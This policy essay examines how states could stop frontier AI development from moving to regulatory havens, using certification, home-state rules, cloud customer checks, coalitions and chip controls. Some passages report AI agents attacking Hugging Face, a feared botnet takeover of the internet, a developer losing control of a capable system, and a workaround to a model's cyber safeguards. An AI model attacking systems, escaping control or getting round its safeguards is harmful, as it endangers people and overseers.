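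Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to require three kinds of licence to earn a certificate: one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, one for the company that trains it, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing to an unlicensed developer. National regulators would inspect their own companies, because states with leading developers would fear that foreign inspectors might pass on trade secrets. A country without the necessary experts could ask the international organisation to do the inspections, which would spare poorer countries some of the burden that FATF reviews place on them.

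Blacklists tend to fail when no government wants the burden of enforcing them. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues would let countries keep their certificates only if they banned imports from uncertified countries. A government would then need to make a political effort to avoid enforcement rather than to begin it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger agreement could collapse if a large market left and others followed.

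No government has set up such an organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of possible treaties, lists it among proposals for developing standards. The idea of monitoring whole countries has support elsewhere, including in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which also cites FATF and the aviation agency as models.

The greatest obstacle is that an auditor would have no agreed standard to apply. FATF grades countries against 40 recommendations, but governments have agreed on no equivalent for advanced AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows how much national laws differ even on the same subject. A duty to report incidents, for example, may or may not specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and the penalty for not sending it. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use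 only absolute prohibitions, while some other countries allow the same kind of activity under conditions. An agreement written for one type of law would be awkward to carry out under the other.

Researchers have begun to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts a country in its top tier for AI agents only if the country has rules on permissions, oversight and traceability and its regulators have acted on them. Its criteria for cross-border enforcement include joint investigations and decisions about foreign AI providers since 2024. These grades could give an auditor a starting point, but a country could apparently meet the criterion on decisions even if its regulator's decisions were bad. FATF had a similar problem with countries that passed laws but didn't enforce them.

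Even an agreed standard would go out of date quickly. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that took 10^24 operations in August 2023 with about 3 × 10^22. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that training run would cost only about $40,000. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need regular adjustment, but a threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover many small companies and universities.

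A ban on goods made with uncertified AI seems unworkable. A customs officer can't tell which model helped an engineer design a car, and a carmaker with hundreds of suppliers may not know either. A ban on the uncertified models themselves would be much easier to enforce.

### Making the home state responsible

Under the global minimum tax, a multinational's home state can tax profits that the company makes in a haven. An AI developer's home state could similarly apply its safety rules to the developer's work everywhere, including training in foreign data centres. It would need to know what the developer was doing abroad, but it could order executives to report this and punish them if they lied. Only a few countries are home to leading developers, so this approach requires less international agreement than certification.

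In June 2026, the United States showed how much power a home state has. On the 12th, its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

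The government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

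On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, though the department's letter gave no details. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

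The order took effect within hours because Anthropic's managers and much of its staff were within reach of American law. Training the models in Argentina would probably not have protected the company. To escape such pressure, a developer would have to move its people and business as well as its computing, which costs far more than renting a foreign data centre.

The June order is weaker evidence that a home state will use this power to make AI safer, because it restricted who could use two models but set no standard for how developers should train or test them. Mayer Brown calls its legal basis novel, because the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was generally not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls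 Directive”* notes that the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic.

A clearer law could solve some of these problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a law. If it covered every model made by an American company, those companies could not avoid it by training in a haven.

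Foreign customers may respond to arbitrary use of this power by avoiding American developers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the lesson they might draw as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." If enough of them moved to developers based elsewhere, the United States would control less of the market. A developer might also decide that its headquarters would be safer in another country.

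In November President Trump proposed a different way to control what American companies do abroad: "a tremendous tax" on those that build AI data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. The Associated Press report that ABC published mentions no safety aim. Trump was urging Americans to accept data centres in their communities and to make the developers pay to build there.

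Such a tax would make it more expensive for American companies to build in a haven, but it would give the haven no reason to improve its rules. With a 10% tax, a company would owe $1 billion on a $10 billion site whether it built in Argentina or Norway, and however carefully the host supervised training. If the United States exempted countries with adequate safety rules, Argentina could save American companies $1 billion on each such site by adopting them. The tax would then work more like the global minimum tax, which gave havens a reason to act before other governments did. It would still not affect companies from China or Europe, or American companies that rented existing sites.

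The minimum tax also lets other countries collect the money if the home state declines. Countries where an AI developer sells its models can similarly impose their own conditions, but this is a weaker safeguard. Governments have less reason to step in when a home state does nothing about AI, because a top-up tax brings in revenue, while inspecting a developer costs money and the benefit is shared with the rest of the world.

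### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks had to report on their customers under FATCA because they needed access to American investments. Cloud companies could similarly report on AI developers, since they rent out the computing that many developers need. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing. The companies would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Under the proposal, the government could order a cloud company to cut off a dangerous customer at any time.

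A cloud company can work out from its bills how much computing a customer has used, without reading the customer's code. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second will do about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is three times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and others, adds that technical data on chip activity can probably show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Cloud companies can't yet confirm what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless they look at its code and data. The technical data could therefore reveal an unlicensed training run, but could not establish that a licensed one was safe. It would still help a regulator in Brussels check a developer's account of its training against the cloud company's records.

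A cloud company seems to have played a part in the June order. Rozenshtein writes that the partner who told the government about Fable's weakness was reportedly Amazon, which provides computing to Anthropic and is one of its largest investors. Amazon apparently did not find the weakness by monitoring Anthropic's training, so the case provides little evidence about the checks Egan and Heim propose. But it suggests that a supplier will sometimes report an important customer, even when the report may reduce the value of its own investment.

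Developers could evade customer checks by splitting their training among several cloud companies. If the customer in the example divided its run equally among four, each would see less than 10^25 operations, and the companies or the government would have to compare records to find the whole run. Developers that own their data centres have no outside supplier to report on them, so Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to keep the same records on themselves. A criminal who needs only a few chips to run a published model would fall below any reasonable threshold.

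The United States began to require some of these checks and then stopped. President Biden ordered cloud companies in October 2023 to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. A year later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin Global (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported in July that the Senate had yet to vote on its own version.

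IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by an AI policy institute, explains that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare machines but misses those who train on a service that the cloud company manages for them. The House version is broader and might also let the department control access to finished models, which would give an order like the one to Anthropic a stronger legal basis. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, introduced in June, under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse.

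The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a foreign data centre that uses advanced American technology needs a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This covers arrangements like those Alibaba and ByteDance have used in South-East Asia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies.

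The rule does little for safety as it stands. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. A data centre in Johor has to find out where its customer is based, but not whether the customer has tested its model. An American start-up could train a dangerous model there without the licence that a careful Chinese developer would need.

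The new rule could nevertheless make safety checks easier to introduce. Data centres will need to identify their large customers and their owners, and a later rule could also require them to report the size of each training run. Bank reporting grew in this way after FATCA.

### Could other countries do this without the United States?

Most of the pressures on havens worked best when the United States supported them. The first OECD blacklist weakened after American support faded, and FATCA relied on banks' need for American markets. A coalition that tried to discipline AI havens today would get little help from Washington. Axios reports that Trump's executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

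The American position is less consistent than this suggests. Ten days after that order, the government stopped Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The administration seems willing to control individual models for national security, but not to write general safety rules that bind American companies. Democrats won control of Congress in November, though Trump could still veto any bill they passed.

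Port inspections offer a better precedent for a coalition without the United States. European authorities began them, and even large registries that Americans had helped to build raised their safety standards in response. The inspections were possible because the ships came to European ports. Leading AI developers also want European customers, so European governments can set conditions without persuading the US or Argentine government.

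A larger coalition could demand more. In the earlier example, a developer expected $2 billion of profit from the EU, so it would accept a standard that cost $500 million but reject one that cost $3 billion. If Japan, Britain and South Korea also adopted the $3 billion standard, and the developer expected profits of $700 million, $500 million and $400 million from them, the total would be $3.6 billion and the developer would do better to comply. It would still comply if only Britain or only South Korea left. But without Japan the total would fall to $2.9 billion, and the developer would abandon the remaining markets unless they relaxed the standard.

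The members would also have to agree on what to demand. Trager and colleagues note that a small club of aligned countries could act faster than a worldwide organisation and share sensitive information more easily, though outsiders might not accept its standards as legitimate. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds the strongest case for cooperation in areas such as model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of cloud companies. A club could begin by accepting one another's evaluations and using the same form for incident reports, which would save developers money and give its inspectors something definite to check.

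| Pressure | What a coalition could do alone | What would stay out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sales | Fine or exclude developers that sell to its members | Models that American companies use only internally |
| Certification | Audit its members and any country that volunteers | The United States and China, unless they agreed |
| Home-state rules | Govern its own developers' work worldwide | The leading American and Chinese developers |
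| Customer checks | Require them in data centres on its territory | Most data centres elsewhere |

The coalition could extend customer checks abroad by making them a condition for selling cloud services to its members. Amazon or Microsoft would then have to check large training customers in Malaysia to keep its European business. This could achieve more than applying European law to the few data centres that European companies have abroad, but the United States would probably treat it as an attack on American companies.

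American retaliation is the greatest risk to any such coalition. The threat of a "revenge tax" helped American multinationals win an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. In that case the United States could point to its own minimum taxes, but it has no comparable general law on AI safety. A coalition that exempted American developers from its AI rules would lose control over many of the most capable models, and those developers could train in a haven and still sell to the coalition's members.

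A coalition could refuse an exemption, but excluding a leading American model would hurt its own hospitals, companies and researchers. If another developer offered a similar model that met the standard, exclusion would hurt them less and the threat of it would be more believable. Similarly, European ports could turn away a dangerous tanker more easily when a safer ship could carry the oil.

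## How much evasion could an AI agreement tolerate?

Any coalition that regulates AI will probably lose some developers to countries outside it. How much this matters depends on the harm that evasion causes. If 10% of a country's tax base escapes, the government loses roughly 10% of its revenue, and the rest still pays for schools and hospitals. An unsafe ship mainly endangers its crew and one stretch of coast, so a country that keeps such ships out of its ports protects itself even if they sail elsewhere.

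Some AI harms grow roughly in proportion to evasion, as lost tax does. If rules prevent nine tenths of AI-assisted fraud, victims lose about a tenth as much as before. Other harms could come from a single developer and reach everyone, including people in countries that supervise their own developers perfectly. This could happen if the developer lost control of a very capable system, or if its model helped someone release an engineered virus.

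In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a case in between (Amodei, 2026). He discusses the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One careless developer would be enough to cause this, but the world could recover.

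### Total effort and the weakest link

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good, such as clean air, was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out two other possibilities.

| Type of good | What everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Dykes around an island |
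| Best shot | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid |

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of dykes around an island. The lowest dyke determines how well the whole island is protected.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, less than total-effort goods, which depend on the sum. If each islander builds part of the dyke around an island, one who builds a low section gets flooded too and can't rely on a neighbour's higher one. Tax havens had no such reason for restraint, because they gained from other countries' losses. An AI haven would suffer in a global disaster too, but its government might count only the harm to its own people. Suppose a country with 0.5% of the world's population can earn $1 billion a year by hosting a careless developer, which adds one percentage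 point to the yearly chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion a year, but the country's share by population is $500 million, so it still profits.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to treaties in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A treaty can help with a total-effort good such as limiting climate change. It may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good such as eradicating a disease, because eradication needs every state to take part and states can stay out of a treaty. The volume's preface suggests that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. In the formal model in Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, countries can fail to eradicate a disease even when the global benefits exceed the costs.

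Barrett also explains why large groups find it hard to punish a country that stays out. If the members respond by supplying less of the good themselves, they suffer too, and the threat becomes less believable as more of them benefit from the good. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States rejected it, for example. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used a different punishment. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on the rest, according to Anomaly (2009), who reviewed Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*

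A coalition on AI faces the same choice of punishments. If it abandoned its own safety rules whenever a haven refused to adopt them, it would mostly endanger itself. Refusing to sell chips to the haven would cost it only the lost sales. But governments have no cheap substitute for the most capable AI, and Anomaly points out that the Montreal Protocol had an easier task than Kyoto because the chemicals it restricted had cheap substitutes.

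Barrett's examples also help to show which countries an AI agreement needs. A climate agreement can do without Monaco, which emits too little to affect the climate, whereas a single country with polio can keep the disease alive. Most countries are like Monaco with respect to frontier training, because they have nowhere to do it, but many more of them matter if the aim is to stop people running a dangerous model that someone has already published.

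### Twenty developers

An example with invented numbers shows what partial coverage can achieve. Suppose twenty developers each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%. If an agreement removes the risk from eighteen of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

The two developers outside the agreement may not stay at a 5% risk each, though. The companies with the most dangerous plans have the most reason to leave, and others may move their riskiest projects outside the agreement too. This happened in shipping, where the worst ships registered under the weakest flags, and in offshore finance, where hidden deposits moved to havens that had not signed treaties. If the two outsiders carry a 20% risk each, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

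| Developers inside the agreement | Developers outside | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Twenty at 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Eighteen at zero | Two at 5% | 10% | 64% |
| Eighteen at zero | Two at 20% | 36% | 99% |
| Eighteen at zero | Two at 40% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Eighteen at 2.5% | Two at 5% | 43% | Almost 100% |

Covering eighteen of the twenty developers helps a great deal here, because an unregulated developer won't necessarily cause an accident. It would achieve nothing if safety were purely a weakest-link good. The benefit would disappear only if the risk from each of the other two developers rose eightfold, to 40%.

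Much of the benefit is extra time. With two outsiders at 5%, the world takes ten years to run the risk it would otherwise run in one year. With two at 20%, it takes a little over two years. The agreement is therefore worth more if people use that time to make AI safer or to bring the outsiders in.

The last row assumes the rules only halve the members' risk. Recruiting both outsiders on the same terms would lower the yearly chance from 43% to 40%, while halving the members' risk again would lower it to 28%. A coalition with weak rules may therefore gain more by improving them than by recruiting the remaining outsiders.

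The example leaves out some important possibilities. If developers use the same flawed method, their accidents will not be independent. Outsiders may have fewer chips and weaker models, so their accidents could be smaller. If the accident is human extinction, even the 10% in the second row is far too high.

### How many countries have to join?

People who fear extinction from AI tend to want the widest agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt must cover every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They believe that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that one project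 anywhere could therefore kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, made a similar point at the US Capitol in April 2026: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." But *MAD problem* (2026), the article that quotes him, considers a US-China agreement more likely than a global one. The two countries house 90% of the world's frontier computing power, so only they can do much to regulate it.

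*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the companies essential to the chip supply are based. Other states would then have a reason to adopt safety rules, because doing so would let them keep buying advanced chips. The paper acknowledges that some would instead smuggle chips, make their own, or find ways to train models with fewer.

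MIRI's proposal also relies on controlling chips, which brings the two sides closer together. In a later defence of the plan, the MIRI Technical Governance Team wrote that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls chip production and access to cloud computing. Not every country would have to sign, as long as none could build superintelligence.

| Proposal | Who has to take part first | How it deals with everyone else |
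|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China | Denies them chips, offers benefits for joining, and uses sanctions or sabotage against dangerous projects |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Five countries in the chip supply chain | Expects them to join to keep access to chips |
| Amodei's plan | Companies in democracies, with government support | Seeks agreement with authoritarian states where possible, while keeping export controls |

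The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that outsiders could still hire researchers from member countries, host a member's secret project, or undercut companies that pay for safety. The draft agreement would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies to fund or assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. It would also offer member countries access to the coalition's computers for approved purposes.

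How long chip controls would work depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need almost five years for a run of 10^24. But if better algorithms keep cutting the required computing by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks four years later. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which is harder to police than large collections of chips.

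The main disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to the MIRI estimate, an agreement between the United States and China could provide about that much time even without enforcement elsewhere. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, because five years might not be enough to learn how to control superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement among a few countries would only be a start. Amodei's company would also bear much of the cost of a long halt, which gives him a reason to favour a shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

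China is the difficult member for any small group. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the talks who say that when American officials tried to discuss AI safety in 2024, their Chinese counterparts refused unless the United States lifted its chip controls. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking China's cooperation. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Denying chips to a small haven is easier because the haven has less to withhold in return.

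In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends joint guidelines with China and cooperation among countries that have national AI institutes. That would leave out many possible havens at first.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries need not have identical rules but must attend to the gaps between them. An agreement has to cover the people and activities relevant to each danger. Covering a few chipmakers, cloud companies and governments may be enough for frontier training for some years, but it is not enough for attacks that use a published model.

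### Decades of negotiation and months of progress

The campaigns against havens mostly took much longer than an AI agreement could afford.

| Campaign | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of bank information | OECD report, 1998 | First automatic exchange under the common standard, 2017 | 19 years |
| Minimum tax on multinationals | OECD report, 1998 | First countries apply it, 2024 | 26 years |
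| American bank reporting law (FATCA) | Passed in 2010 | First information from foreign banks, 2015 | 5 years |
| Nauru's offshore banks | FATF blacklist, 2000 | Licences cancelled, 2003 | 3 years |

AI capabilities spread much faster. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Nineteen years is 57 times as long. The lag varies with the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which is still less than a fifth of the three years it took to close Nauru's banks.

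The four-month lag measures how soon someone publishes a comparable model, not how soon a haven could train one. Chinese companies with large computing resources make many of the strongest open models. An agreement that included China could lengthen the lag if it led those companies to publish less. Without China, they could keep publishing as they do now, even if every small country joined.

Delay also does more lasting damage with AI than with tax. Governments that had failed for decades to find hidden deposits could still tax many of them once banks began to report, but they can't recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them.

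Governments can act faster if they don't have to renegotiate every technical detail. MIRI's draft would let a technical body change the computing limits immediately when delay posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the agreement's governing council objected.
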